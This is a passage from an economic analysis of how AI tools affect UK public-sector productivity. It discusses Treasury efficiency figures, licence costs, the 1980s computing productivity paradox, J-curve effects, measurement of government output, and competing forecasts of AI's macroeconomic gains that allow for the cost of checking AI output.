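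That method can hide where a saving came from. Suppose the permit office also issues 16,000 residents' parking permits, which take half an hour each. The two services together cost £600,000 in pay, and the finance team divides that by 32,000 permits to get £18.75 each. The new tool then cuts the cost of disabled permits by £120,000 and doesn't change the cost of residents' permits. On the finance team's figures, each type of permit now costs £15, so both services appear to have improved by a fifth.

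More detailed costing can show where an AI tool would help. Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes, has an online application form, but caseworkers had to retype the answers into several separate old systems, which made each claim relatively expensive to process. A tool that drafted letters to claimants would not reduce that cost.

Departments are neither required nor given enough incentive to use detailed costs, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Govt's hazy understanding of the cost of public services must be improved*. Officials now have guidance, *Service Costing in Government*, and a time diary is one cheap way to start. The Office for National Statistics asks a sample of public employees to keep one for two days in blocks of five or ten minutes, and a department could do the same before it buys a tool and again a year later.

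### What the Treasury counted

HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, published its first full-year figures under the current efficiency target on 21 October 2026. Departments reported £9.2bn of efficiencies for 2025–26, along with £7.2bn of other savings such as cancelled programmes. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) divides the efficiencies into six categories.

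| Category | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and service redesign | 2,590 | 28.2% |
| Other, not broken down | 2,398 | 26.1% |
| Workforce and organisation | 1,934 | 21.0% |
| Markets and competition (mainly better contracts) | 1,364 | 14.8% |
| Estates and condition | 539 | 5.9% |
| Technology and digital transformation | 366 | 4.0% |

The £366m for technology covers automation, online services and the retirement of old systems, so AI accounts for only part of it. The Treasury does not say how much, and it does not mention AI in any of its four published examples. HM Revenue & Customs saved about £26m by cutting back software licences and hosting and by retiring old systems. The Department for Work and Pensions saved about £24m by improving its online services so that fewer people needed to phone. The other two examples are LED lighting in NHS buildings and tighter control of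 government advertising.

The £366m figure probably leaves out some digital gains. The Treasury counts digital process redesign as service redesign, and a department that cuts posts after automating a task might reasonably report the saving under workforce. About 80% of the "Other" category is a single total from NHS England. If technology made up the same share of "Other" as it does of the rest, the figure would rise to just under £500m.

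Departments supplied the savings figures. Treasury officials checked them with departments' finance teams, but the National Audit Office did not audit them. The Institute for Government's *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* (2026) calls on the chancellor to publish as much detail as the previous government did. In one respect the figures are stricter than most estimates of AI savings, because departments have to subtract the cost of achieving the savings.

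Even so, some of the £9.2bn may not have reduced any budget. HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025), which sets the rules for these returns, gives the example of ten staff who answer 100 queries an hour, then 150 with a new IT system. The department may report this "non-cash releasing" gain as an efficiency although it spends as much on staff as before. The Treasury says the gain would be cashable if managers chose to cut the budget instead of accepting the extra output.

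The framework has six stages for cashable savings, numbered 0 to 5. At stage 4 the department has finished the work the project required, and at stage 5 its actual spending has fallen. A department that has installed an AI tool and still employs the same people has reached stage 4 at most. The saving must also last and must not push unplanned costs onto another public body. A faster benefits decision that sends more claimants to a tribunal would fail the last condition if the appeals were traced to the tool.

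The £366m is less than 1% of the £45bn a year that the government hopes to gain from digitisation. But the £45bn covers the whole public sector, has no target date, and includes staff time and reduced fraud, while the £366m is one category of the gains that departments reported in their day-to-day budgets in one year, after costs. Since efficiencies have to last, departments that added another £366m every year would be gaining about £3.7bn a year after a decade. They would need to add gains much faster to come near £45bn, which better tools might allow.

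### A licence at £277 a year

Office software used to be an occasional capital purchase but is now an annual charge on the running budget. In a 2026 speech, Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, asked who was making sure that Copilot licences delivered gains to set against that charge (Government Transformation, *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency*, 2026).

Britain spends £260bn a year on 6.2 million public employees, or about £42,000 each, which is roughly £26 an hour at 1,600 hours a year. A user who saves 19 minutes a day over 216 working days saves 68 hours, worth about £1,790. That is more than six times the 2025 list price of a licence, £277.20. The gain shrinks if staff put only part of that time to measurable use.

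| Share of the 19 minutes put to measurable use | Value a year | Value minus licence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £1,790 | £1,520 |
| 50% | £900 | £620 |
| 25% | £450 | £170 |
| 15% | £270 | about zero |
| 10% | £180 | −£100 |
| None | £0 | −£277 |

The licence breaks even if it saves about three minutes a day, or 15 minutes a week, close to the 13 minutes that the Australian Treasury calculated for one of its own grades. Many users probably save that much, but nobody has measured how many do. The 19-minute figure may be too high, and it omits any checking done by colleagues. Each minute a day that a manager spends on such checks reduces the licence's value by about £94 a year.

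For the budget holder, a thousand licences cost £277,000 a year in cash and free staff time nominally equivalent to 43 posts. The department has to leave seven posts empty to cover that cost. If it leaves none empty, its spending rises by £277,000, however well staff use the time.

### Cutting the budget first

The British government has committed to budget cuts before anyone has shown that AI saves the time needed to absorb them. At the 2025 Spending Review, departments agreed to cut administration budgets by 16% by 2029–30. The Institute for Government estimated that this might require about 40,000 job cuts (Markson, *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates*, 2026). If AI assistants saved each of the 555,000 civil servants 19 minutes a day, and staff wasted none of it, the total would equal nearly 24,000 posts, so the assistants could cover at most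 about three-fifths of the estimated job cuts.

Departments also expect savings from shared services, fewer consultants and cheaper grades of staff. All 17 main departments promised workforce savings in the *Departmental Efficiency Plans* that accompanied the review, and most expected digital and AI tools to contribute. The auditors who examined workforce planning noted that the published plans do not explain how departments arrived at the figures. They recommended that the Treasury tell departments how to calculate workforce savings from digital tools and how to report the savings achieved.

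Davies has nonetheless called the current plans "more soundly based" than earlier ones and thinks some parts of government could aim higher, according to Markson's *Government efficiency plans could be more ambitious, says NAO boss* (2026). Harvey-Rich (2026) is more cautious. In *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions*, written for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, he argues that the government should concentrate on its existing ambitious plans before seeking further savings. Most of the planned savings are in frontline services, which account for £14bn by 2028–29, against about £2bn from administration, according to Civil Service World's *Promising to do more with less has obvious attractions*.

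If a department cuts posts when AI has not freed the staff time those posts provided, the remaining staff do less work or do it worse, and the saving does not count as an efficiency under the Treasury's definition. Canada made this mistake with its Phoenix payroll system, when pay advisers left before the software could do their work.

### Staff numbers and backlogs so far

The civil service had 555,000 staff at the end of 2025, the most since 2006. During that year the Cabinet Office shrank by 1,225 people, the Ministry of Defence by 880 and the environment department by 860. HM Revenue & Customs added 4,570 as it strengthened its tax compliance work, and the Department for Work and Pensions added 1,385. The reductions are not evidence that AI replaced anyone, because departments were also cutting budgets and changing priorities. The Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, told MPs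 in June 2026 that workforce plans did not yet adequately reflect how AI would change the workforce.

It is hard to find a published case of a department showing that AI reduced its staff or its backlog. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals. In a London study led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, doctors using software that listens to consultations and writes the notes spent 51.7% less time on paperwork and treated 13.4% more patients per shift. This is better evidence than a survey because it counts patients and already reflects any checking the doctors did during the shift, though it does not account for errors discovered later.

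The estimate in the government's ten-year health plan applies the result to every emergency department in England, giving capacity for 9,259 more patients a day. That is 13.4% of about 69,000, presumably the number who already attend each day. Emergency departments cannot treat more patients than arrive, so the benefit would have to appear as shorter waits or fewer shifts. Neither is guaranteed, because patients also wait for scans and beds.

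Other examples are still forecasts or time savings. Davies said that AI tools that redact police video and audio could save over 11,000 days a month if every force used them, equivalent to roughly 600 posts. The Treasury's framework credits Scout, a tool that analyses the documents of major government projects, with halving review time. It adds that the saving could count as an efficiency if a department can measure and evidence it.

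The hours saved in the probation service are unlikely to reduce its budget. Managers had underestimated the staff needed to supervise sentences by about a third, or 5,400 full-time posts. The Ministry of Justice's forecast saving of 450,000 hours a year from Justice Transcribe equals about 280 posts, or 5% of that gap. Officers who get ten minutes back can spend them on overdue work, which may well make the public safer. The service has since recorded how long its frontline tasks take, so the ministry now has a baseline for testing the ten-minute saving.

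### Where the rest of the time goes

Saved time may be lost if it neither reduces spending nor increases the number of cases handled. If an official finishes a briefing early but spends the extra time rereading it and answering email that could have waited, her department has paid for an AI licence and received the same work, so its productivity has fallen slightly.

The department's accounts would look the same even if the saved time had done some good. Suppose she is paid for 37 hours a week but works 40 to keep up. Saving 19 minutes a day cuts her real week to about 38.4 hours and raises her output per hour worked by 4%. Her salary and output stay the same, so the department's figures don't change. She may also write a better briefing, or be less likely to resign. Keeping her helps the department, because new recruits start slowly and take up colleagues' time. HM Revenue & Customs expects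 its productivity to dip for this reason whenever it brings in new compliance staff.

Time saved by AI may reduce unpaid overtime and strain on staff and improve decisions, or it may be absorbed by email. Both explanations are plausible, and the balance probably differs between teams. People who bought a tool that shows no results have a reason to favour the first, but managers can check parts of it by comparing teams that use the tool with similar teams that don't. If the teams with the tool have no fewer resignations, sick days or successful appeals after a year or two, the time has probably gone on email. Unpaid overtime is harder to trace because some departments do not record even paid hours.

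## Why was computing slow to appear in productivity statistics?

Economists had similar trouble finding the benefits of computers in the 1980s. Firms and governments were spending heavily on machines that people plainly found useful, while measured productivity grew more slowly than before. In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch between investment and productivity growth the productivity paradox.

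Productivity looked weakest in office work. *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993), a review of the research up to then, reports that computing power in the US economy had grown more than a hundredfold since 1970. Yet the economist Stephen Roach had calculated that output per office worker fell by 6.6% between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per production worker rose by 16.9%. Studies of individual businesses also found little benefit. One followed 60 business units for five years and found that computers had added almost nothing to output. Another estimated that an extra dollar spent on computers in US manufacturing bought about 80 cents of value.

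Brynjolfsson thought people had read too much into some of these figures. If a firm hires a clerk to plan its deliveries and then needs two fewer drivers, it has more office workers for each delivery but is more productive. Computers were also a small part of the economy. They were worth about 10% of a year's national output, so at a return of 20% a year they had raised output by about 2% in total. Spread over the 30 years it took to install them, that was about 0.06% a year, too little to detect among everything else that affects growth.

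### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson sorted the proposed explanations for the results of firm-level studies into four groups: mismeasurement, delay, redistribution and mismanagement. The first two imply that computers were a good investment whose benefits were not yet visible, because statisticians were measuring badly or firms needed time to learn. The other two imply that the economy was getting little for its money, because firms were only taking business from each other or were buying and using computers badly.

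Statisticians did mismeasure output. Cash machines let people withdraw money at midnight, but they also led customers to write fewer cheques, which could lower a bank's measured output. When two economists corrected for such problems in US finance, insurance and property, their estimate of annual productivity growth between 1973 and 1987 rose by 2.3 percentage points. But if statisticians miss 5% of output every year, they still get the growth rate right, so mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it gets worse.

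Mismeasurement recently hid productivity growth in Britain, though the error was in hours worked rather than output. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used to ask people how many hours they worked, and their answers increasingly overstated the true figure. Taylor (2026) explains in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* that a better method raised the estimate of growth in output per hour from 0.7% to 1.3% a year for 2009 to 2019. The slowdown after the 2008 financial crisis still appeared in the revised figures, so mismeasurement can account for a good part of a productivity puzzle and leave much of it unexplained.

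Redistribution fits the evidence least well. A shop can use computers to win customers from the shop next door, but the two together sell no more than before. If this were why computing was slow to appear in the statistics, studies of individual firms should have found gains even when the economy as a whole had none, but many found nothing. Redistribution also cannot explain why US productivity later sped up.

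Computing was slow to appear in productivity statistics because organisations took time to reorganise work around it. The economic historian Paul David compared computers with the electric motors that factories began to install around 1900. Steam-powered factories had placed their machines around the shafts and belts that carried power from a central engine. Electricity removed the need for this, but large gains came only about twenty years later, when firms built new factories laid out to follow the flow of work. An office that gives its staff an AI drafting assistant but keeps every form, signature and approval is much like an early electric factory that kept its old layout.

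From about 1995, output per hour in the United States grew nearly twice as fast as it had over the previous two decades. Economists credited much of the improvement to computers, both in the industry that made them and in the firms that used them. In *Information Technology and Economic Performance*, Dedrick, Gurbaxani and Kraemer reviewed more than 50 articles and reported that studies from the 1980s had found no link between computers and productivity, but a decade of later work consistently found a positive one.

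The revival lasted only about ten years. In a lecture titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) pointed out that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 developed countries. In Australia it fell from 2.2% a year to 1.2%. Some economists, such as Robert Gordon, conclude that recent technology is less important than people think. Others think the gains are delayed because firms are again learning to use a new technology. This second explanation is hard to refute, because people can always attribute disappointing results to firms needing more time.

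Mismanagement explains why results vary so much. A study of 138 medical wholesalers found that heavy users of computers tended to perform either very well or very badly, which suggests that computers helped well-organised firms and confused the others. Brynjolfsson also warned that faster computers could turn each person who handles the information into a bottleneck, and that spending more on machines would not help until managers dealt with these bottlenecks. The software company whose reviewers could not keep up with AI-written code had this problem.

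### The J-curve

Mismeasurement and delay can have the same cause. A firm that adopts an important new technology has to redesign its procedures, train staff and learn by trial and error. This work is an investment, because it makes the firm more productive for years, but accountants and statisticians mostly treat it as a running cost. Measured productivity therefore dips while the firm does this work and rises when the benefits arrive. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) names this pattern after the shape of the letter.

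Suppose one of the permit office's ten caseworkers spends a year redesigning forms and training colleagues, while the other nine decide 14,400 applications. For the next five years, all ten do casework, and the new procedures let each decide 1,760 applications a year instead of 1,600. After that the redesign is out of date.

| Period | Decisions a year | Measured productivity | Productivity with the redesign counted |
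|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 16,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 14,400 | 90 | 100 |
| Years 2 to 6 | 17,600 | 110 | 108 |

In year 1 the office produced £360,000 worth of decisions, at £25 each, and a redesign that cost £40,000 in pay. A measure that counts only the decisions shows productivity falling by 10% that year. For the next five years it shows productivity 10% higher than before the redesign, which slightly overstates the gain because the office also uses up £8,000 worth of the redesign each year. If the office instead kept a fifth of a post on redesign permanently, productivity would settle at about 8% above its original level whether or not the redesign work was counted, because the office would be replacing its hidden investment as fast as it wore out.

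For a whole economy, the error in the growth of total factor productivity is

$$g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{measured}} = m\,s\,(g_I - g_K)$$

Here $m$ is the hidden investment per pound of visible investment in the technology, $s$ is visible investment as a share of output, and $g_I$ and $g_K$ are the growth rates of that investment and of the stock it has built up. Suppose firms spend 2% of output on computers and £3 on reorganisation for every £1 spent on computers. If investment grows by 20% a year and the stock by 10%, statisticians understate productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock still grows by 10%, they overstate it by 0.3 points.

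Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, counting hidden investment in software and computer hardware, US productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period, decades after firms bought their first computers. The researchers found that the effects of AI were small but growing. For AI to explain the whole slowdown in US growth in 2017, firms would have needed to make $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for every dollar they visibly spent on it. The researchers thought this plausible for 2017, but not for earlier years, when AI spending was much lower.

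The weak point is the method for estimating hidden investment. It compares a firm's stock market value with the assets on its books and attributes much of the difference to things like training and better procedures. Market power or investors' optimism can also raise a share price, and then the estimate is too high. Government offices have no share price, so the method can't be used to estimate their hidden investment.

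A department can therefore claim to be in the dip of a J-curve with little risk of contradiction, because a failing project looks the same in its first years as one that will succeed. The cost of running Canada's payroll rose under the Phoenix system and did not come back down. A manager can at least ask what the extra work is building and whether the hours spent on it are falling.

### Is checking a temporary cost?

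Checking AI output also takes caseworkers away from deciding applications, but unlike the redesign that contributes to the dip, which helps with every later case, checking a letter mostly helps with that letter. Statisticians already count the checker's hours as labour, so if checking slows an office down permanently, a low productivity figure is correct.

Some of the work is an investment, however. The permit office could have its tool attach the relevant page of the file to each claim. In the earlier example, this cut the best length for a check from 19 minutes to 11, which saves about 2,130 hours a year over 16,000 cases. If the change takes one person a year to set up, the time saved makes up for the setup time in nine months. Staff also learn where a tool tends to go wrong, and they can learn from a good sample that some groups of cases need only a light check.

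The remaining 11 minutes per case still add up to over 2,900 hours a year, or nearly two posts. Better models would reduce this time and may nearly eliminate it for simple renewals, but contested medical evidence will probably always need checking.

Even the temporary costs can recur. When the model changes, an office has to draw a new sample and perhaps retrain its staff. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, productivity may dip repeatedly, each time before the office has had the full benefit of the previous model. The electric motor, by contrast, worked the same way for decades after a factory had learned to use it.

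The extra work may also fall on another organisation. *An Old Challenge in the New Era* (Hoskins, 2025) gives the example of a police force that uses AI to write witness statements. Officers spend less time on reports, but if the statements are less accurate, prosecutors have to verify them and courts have to deal with challenges. The police could truthfully report a gain every year even if the justice system as a whole became slower.

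### Police departments

Police work involves a lot of record-keeping, and American police departments bought computers quickly. In a national survey, fewer than 20% of departments used computers in 1987, but more than 90% did by 2003. *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Garicano and Heaton, 2007) combines this survey with FBI crime figures for thousands of departments. It compares each department with itself over time, and measures computer use by how many of nine tasks, such as dispatching officers and recording arrests, the department had computerised.

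Departments that had computerised all nine tasks employed roughly 6% to 9% more people than those that had computerised none. They also gave recruits 100 to 200 more hours of training, and the share of their staff in technical support was four to seven percentage points higher. But departments with more computers did not solve a larger share of crimes or have less crime. The economists also looked for benefits by the next survey, usually three years later, and found none. This is evidence against a short delay, but not against one as long as David's.

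Part of the problem was measurement. Police departments that kept their records on computers recorded about 10% more offences. The increase was in crimes such as theft, which often go unrecorded, but not in murder or car theft, which people nearly always report. Suppose a department records 1,000 crimes and makes arrests for 220. If new software leads officers to record another 100 small thefts, with no more arrests, the share of crimes solved falls from 22% to 20%, although policing is no worse. AI notes could have a similar effect in probation or social work, where a fuller record may contain more concerns to follow up. Even after allowing for better recording, however, Garicano and Heaton found no clear gain from computers alone.

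The economists did find a gain in departments that had changed how they worked. Compstat, which began in New York in 1994, combines computerised crime maps with regular meetings where local commanders have to explain what they are doing about the patterns. The economists looked for departments with five features of this approach: computer analysis of crime, a problem-solving method, the use of results to set priorities and judge performance, officers assigned to areas, and better-educated recruits. Departments with all five solved about 2.2 percentage points more of their crimes, a gain of roughly 10%. Each feature on its own made almost no difference.

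The evidence for the Compstat result is weaker than the evidence that computers alone did not help. The survey asked about these practices only from 1997, so the economists could not follow departments from before they changed and had to compare departments with each other. A department that adopts all five practices may simply have better managers. Other researchers dispute how much Compstat reduced crime. Still, the pattern matches what happened in American firms and in the two Brasília offices, where a new manager, a new procedure and a chatbot arrived together.

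### State governments

Research on American state governments is more favourable to computers. *Are Computers Boosting Productivity?* (Lee and Perry, 1999) compared the size of all 50 state economies from 1990 to 1995 with their governments' computers, staff and other resources. Lee and Perry chose governments partly because states, unlike firms, do not use computers to take customers from each other, so the result could not reflect gains made at other states' expense. States whose governments had more computing power had larger economies, after allowing for population and for lasting differences between states. There was no sign of a one-year lag between the two.

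The size of the effect is hard to believe. In a state with an economy of $100bn and government computers worth $100m, another $10m of computers would be associated with $160m of extra output a year. A more likely explanation is that growing states collect more tax and can buy more computers. Lee and Perry tested for this and found no evidence of it, but such tests can miss a real effect in a small sample. Lee and Perry also found that states with a chief information officer, a senior official in charge of computing, got more from their computers. Because the method removes lasting differences between states, that result depends on the states that changed their arrangements during those six years.

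Later studies looked at government spending. *Information Technology and Administrative Efficiency in U.S. State Governments* (Pang, Tafti and Krishnan, 2014) found that each extra dollar of computing budget was associated with $1.13 of efficiency gains. *Do CIO IT Budgets Explain Bigger or Smaller Governments?* (Pang, Tafti and Krishnan, 2016) estimated a reduction in total state spending of up to $3.49 for each extra dollar in the chief information officer's budget. *Is Government IT Spending Worth It?* (Pang, 2015), a report for managers, gave an average saving of $4.05. All three results point to a gain, but they measure different things, and its estimated size depends heavily on the method.

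The $4.05 figure comes from comparing each state's spending with that of an imaginary, perfectly efficient state. Pang counted four outputs for each state: students at public universities, miles of highway, people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and prison inmates. He then estimated the lowest cost at which a state could provide them. Missouri scored 1.10, which means it spent 10% above this minimum, and the average state spent 12% above it. States whose chief information officers had larger budgets came closer to the minimum.

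At the average budget of $20.54 per resident, a return of $4.05 on every dollar would save about $83, or 3% of what a state spends, which is large but not absurd. The comparison does not account for quality. A state that crowds its prisons and neglects its highways looks efficient because it spends less on the same number of inmates and miles of road. Well-run states may also be more likely both to invest in computers and to control their costs.

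Savings also varied widely between states. California saved an estimated $17.90 per dollar, while some states lost money. States whose chief information officer post was created by law saved an average of $5.10 per dollar, but in other states an extra dollar raised costs by $1.26. Pang believes that officers with legal authority can make agencies share systems and standards. As with the police, the benefit seems to depend on who can change how the organisation works, though better-run states may be more likely to give their information officers this authority.

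### How statisticians count what government produces

Most public services have no market price, so statisticians in most countries long valued government output at what it cost to produce. If an office decided a million claims for £100m one year and the same number equally well for £90m the next, with prices unchanged, its measured output would fall by 10% and its measured productivity would stay the same.

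| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Cost | £100m | £90m | −10% |
| Output valued at cost | £100m | £90m | −10% |
| Productivity, output valued at cost | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Claims decided per £1m | 10,000 | 11,111 | +11% |

If statisticians value output at cost, the office appears to produce less and its productivity appears unchanged. No AI tool could raise productivity on this measure. If statisticians count claims instead, productivity rises by 11%.

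British statisticians now count much of what public services do, such as operations and pupils taught. They weight each activity by its cost, so a hip replacement counts for more than a blood test, and they adjust some services for quality. For services that are hard to count, such as defence, they have traditionally assumed that output equals input. If a third of services were measured this way and every service became 3% more productive, the statistics would show a rise of only 2%.

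Direct counts are better than surveys of time saved, because the cost includes the hours that staff spend on checking. But they can miss errors, or even count them as extra output. If the permit office counts each fresh decision after an appeal, a wrong refusal adds to its output. Counting telephone calls has the same fault as counting cheques did in banking, because an agency with a better website would receive fewer calls and its measured output would fall.

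On official figures, UK public service productivity grew by only 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, or about 4.5% in total, then fell sharply in the pandemic. In May 2026 ONS estimated that productivity rose by 0.4% in 2024, as output grew by 3.5% and inputs by 3.0%, but was still 3.7% below its 2019 level. It was therefore close to its level in 1997, when most public services did not yet have websites.

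Some of the gains from 27 years of computing were improvements in quality that nobody counted. Services may also have become harder to provide as the population aged, and productivity might have fallen without computers. The figures are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, but they give little support to the idea that new technology by itself makes government more productive.

The statistics are also too imprecise to show the early effects of AI. The ONS first estimated that productivity did not grow in 2024, then raised the figure to 0.4% after receiving new data on social care spending. That revision is as large as two years of normal growth. The £366m of technology efficiencies that departments reported for 2025–26 is less than 0.1% of public spending. Even if every claimed saving is real, the effect of AI in government is now too small to see in the total, as the effect of computers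 was in Brynjolfsson's calculation.

Statisticians sometimes disagree about the productivity of a single service too. For healthcare, the ONS follows national accounts rules, while NHS England uses more recent internal data and adjusts for inflation differently. The ONS still labels the quarterly estimates in *Public service productivity, quarterly, UK* (2026) "official statistics in development".

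The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) reports that nobody had yet produced an agreed view of whether the promised AI gains were feasible or what they would cost. The review commissioned two trial surveys that could help to fill this gap. One asked organisations how they managed their work, and 42% had tested, used or planned to use AI. When asked what stopped them from improving their management, 58% mentioned cost and 41% lack of time. Researchers could use this survey to test whether technology in Britain helps mainly where management is good, as it seemed to in American police departments.

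The ONS ran the other survey, a time diary for public employees, in February 2024, when few of them had an AI assistant. It is considering whether to repeat the survey, partly to follow the use of AI. If future diaries listed checking AI output as a separate activity, they would show whether staff spend less time on it as they get used to the tools.

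## What do these costs imply for forecasts of AI's economic impact?

Any effect of AI is still too small to see in the productivity statistics, so economists who forecast the next decade start from individual tasks. They estimate how much of the economy's work AI could do, how much of it firms will hand over and how much that will save. Haskel and Corrado report that such forecasts range from 0.12 to 3.5 extra percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. American labour productivity has grown by about 2.1% a year since 1947, so AI would barely change growth at the low end and would more than double it at the high end.

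### Acemoglu's calculation

Most of these forecasters rely on Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. If a task accounts for 5% of an economy's costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for about 1% less. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. His calculation multiplies four numbers:

$$G = E \times A \times c \times L$$

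Here $G$ is the rise in total factor productivity over ten years, $E$ the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do, and $A$ the share of those tasks for which AI is worth paying for. The other two are $c$, the average saving in labour cost, and $L$, labour's share of the cost of the tasks. With Acemoglu's values,

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.007$$

The gain is 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Labour productivity rises faster, by about 0.12 points a year, because firms also buy more equipment as their workers become more productive.

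The 19.9% comes from researchers who rated how much of each task a language model could do. The 23% comes from a study that compared the cost of computer vision systems, which interpret images, with the wages they would save. The 27% is the average result of two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support. Acemoglu expects the gain to shrink as people use AI for harder tasks, since both experiments covered work that AI learns easily.

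### Why other forecasts are higher

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a result nearly ten times as large:

$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.57 \approx 0.068$$

The higher forecast is 0.68 percentage points a year. Its exposure figure comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, which puts 60% of American work within AI's reach. It raises the share worth automating to 50% because computing costs fall by about 22% a year, and raises the saving per task to 40% by including an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster. Exposure accounts for a factor of 3.0 in the gap between the two forecasts, the share worth automating for 2.2 and the saving per task for 1.5. With the lowest and highest values considered plausible, the higher forecast ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

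Much of the disagreement about exposure comes from how economists read one set of ratings. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast, Arnon (2025) explains why he puts exposure at 40% when Acemoglu puts it at 20%. Acemoglu counted only tasks rated as ones where AI could do at least 90% of the work, while Arnon also counted those rated between 50% and 90%. Arnon kept the 23%, assumed that savings would grow from 25% to 40% over several decades, and based the pace of adoption on technologies such as cloud computing. He forecasts that AI will raise total factor productivity by 1.5% by 2035, with the boost to annual growth peaking at 0.2 percentage points in 2032.

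Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD forecast in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in Britain and the United States. For each sector, they multiply a 30% gain per task by the sector's exposure to AI and by the share of firms that will use AI in their core business. They expect that share to reach between 30% and 60% in Britain by 2034, although they had to estimate even its current level because British survey data were not comparable. The group has also slightly raised its range for total factor productivity in the United States, from 0.3–0.7 points in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) to 0.3–0.9 points in a later abstract quoted by the blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*.

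Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could automate 25% of American working hours. Its baseline estimate is a 15% rise in labour productivity, Fortune (2026) reported in January. Over ten years of widespread adoption, that is about 1.5 percentage points a year, the figure in Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*. The same article estimates that AI will add only 0.4 points to American GDP growth by 2034.

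Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), is more cautious. In November 2025 it assumed that AI would add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth by 2030, according to Resultsense (2025), a business website. *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* (Moore) reported that the OBR expected trend growth of 1.0% in that year. In its October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the OBR left its medium-term forecast for total factor productivity unchanged from March and called it "a highly uncertain judgement". Jonathan Haskel, who now sits on the committee responsible for that forecast, has used investment trends to make his own estimate with Corrado of AI's contribution to productivity growth. They put it at up to 1 percentage point a year for the United States and about 0.3 for Europe, according to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that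 hosted him.

The table converts the forecasts of total factor productivity into labour productivity by dividing by 0.57, which assumes that investment keeps pace.

| Forecast | Work exposed to AI | Share of it affected | Saving or gain per task | Extra labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.12 |
| Arnon, to 2035 | 40% | 23%, rising | 25%, rising | about 0.3 |
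| OBR, by 2030 | not itemised | not itemised | not itemised | 0.2 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, UK and US | varies by sector | 30–60% of firms | 30% | 0.4–1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 25% of hours | widespread | not itemised | 1.5 |

### Where checking enters the formula

Verification overhead lowers the saving on each task, and it also removes some tasks altogether, because an office should not use AI where checking takes longer than the tool saves. If $w_i$ is the share of the economy's output that comes from task $i$, $g_i$ the gross saving on it and $v_i$ the cost of checking and repair, both as shares of the old labour cost, the formula becomes

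$$G = L \sum_i w_i \max(0,\; g_i - v_i)$$

Suppose that sorting invoices, drafting letters and assessing medical evidence are equally large tasks, and that AI cuts the labour cost of each by 40% before anyone checks the output. Checking and repair then add back 5% of the original cost for invoices, 25% for letters and 50% for medical evidence. AI therefore saves 35% on invoices and 15% on letters, but raises the cost of medical evidence by 10%. An organisation that uses AI only for invoices and letters saves an average of 16.7% across the three tasks, less than half of the 40% it might have expected. If it cannot tell that it is losing time on medical evidence and uses AI there too, it saves 13.3%. People estimate their own time savings poorly enough that this mistake is likely.

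Forecasters already include some of this cost. In the customer support experiment, researchers counted the problems each agent solved per hour, so the time agents spent reading the AI's suggestions lowered the measured gain. Subtracting that time again would count it twice. But such an experiment leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing the work later and any mistakes found after the experiment ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts typical gains at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. The studies cover different tasks, but checking and integration costs probably explain some of the difference.

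Arnon acknowledges that his forecast does not account for AI making products worse. The usual way of measuring exposure to AI has a related weakness. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), raters judge whether AI could halve the time a task takes while preserving quality. This assumes the output is good, but in an office somebody has to check that it is.

The largest omission in these forecasts may be the effect of checking time on the share of tasks worth automating. Aghion and Bunel more than double that share because computing gets cheaper, which makes sense for a computer vision system that is expensive to build and run. But the permit office already pays very little for each AI draft. Whether the draft is worth having depends on the caseworker's 15 minutes of checking, which cheaper computing does not shorten.

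Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could automate 25% of work hours and forecasts a 15% rise in productivity. Cutting hours by a quarter with output unchanged would raise output per hour by a third, so the bank assumes that much of the potential gain is not realised. Any allowance for checking must be part of that shortfall. The OBR's figure of 0.2 points is a judgement about the whole economy and cannot be broken down in this way.

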